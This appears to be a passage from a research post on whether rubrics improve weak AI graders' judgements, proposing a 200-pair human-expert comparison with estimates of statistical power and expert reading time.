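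This explanation fits *Aligning Autoresearch*, where rubrics transferred between strong judges but did not fix a weak judge's grading. A grader's ability may therefore matter more than whether it wrote the rubric itself. This might also help explain why Ye and Benton's rubrics improved the grading of stories but not of research plans, since judging a plan depends more on technical knowledge. But their two experiments used different graders, so the comparison is only suggestive.

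### What a test with human experts would take

A team could test Ye and Benton's rubrics against people without training a policy on human gradings. It could show experts 200 pairs of outputs, ask which output in each pair is better, and measure how often the weak grader agrees with the experts, with and without its rubric. If agreement is around 65 per cent, the standard error is about 3.4 points, so the test would detect a gain of ten points but not a gain of three.

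The time experts need would depend mostly on the task. A pair of 1,000-word stories takes eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so 200 pairs would take about 27 hours. At the pace of Goel and colleagues' experts, 200 pairs of research plans would take 150 hours. Having two experts judge some of the same pairs would also be worthwhile, because it would show how often experts agree. The team could reuse the judgements for every candidate rubric, since only the weak grader would have to read the pairs again.
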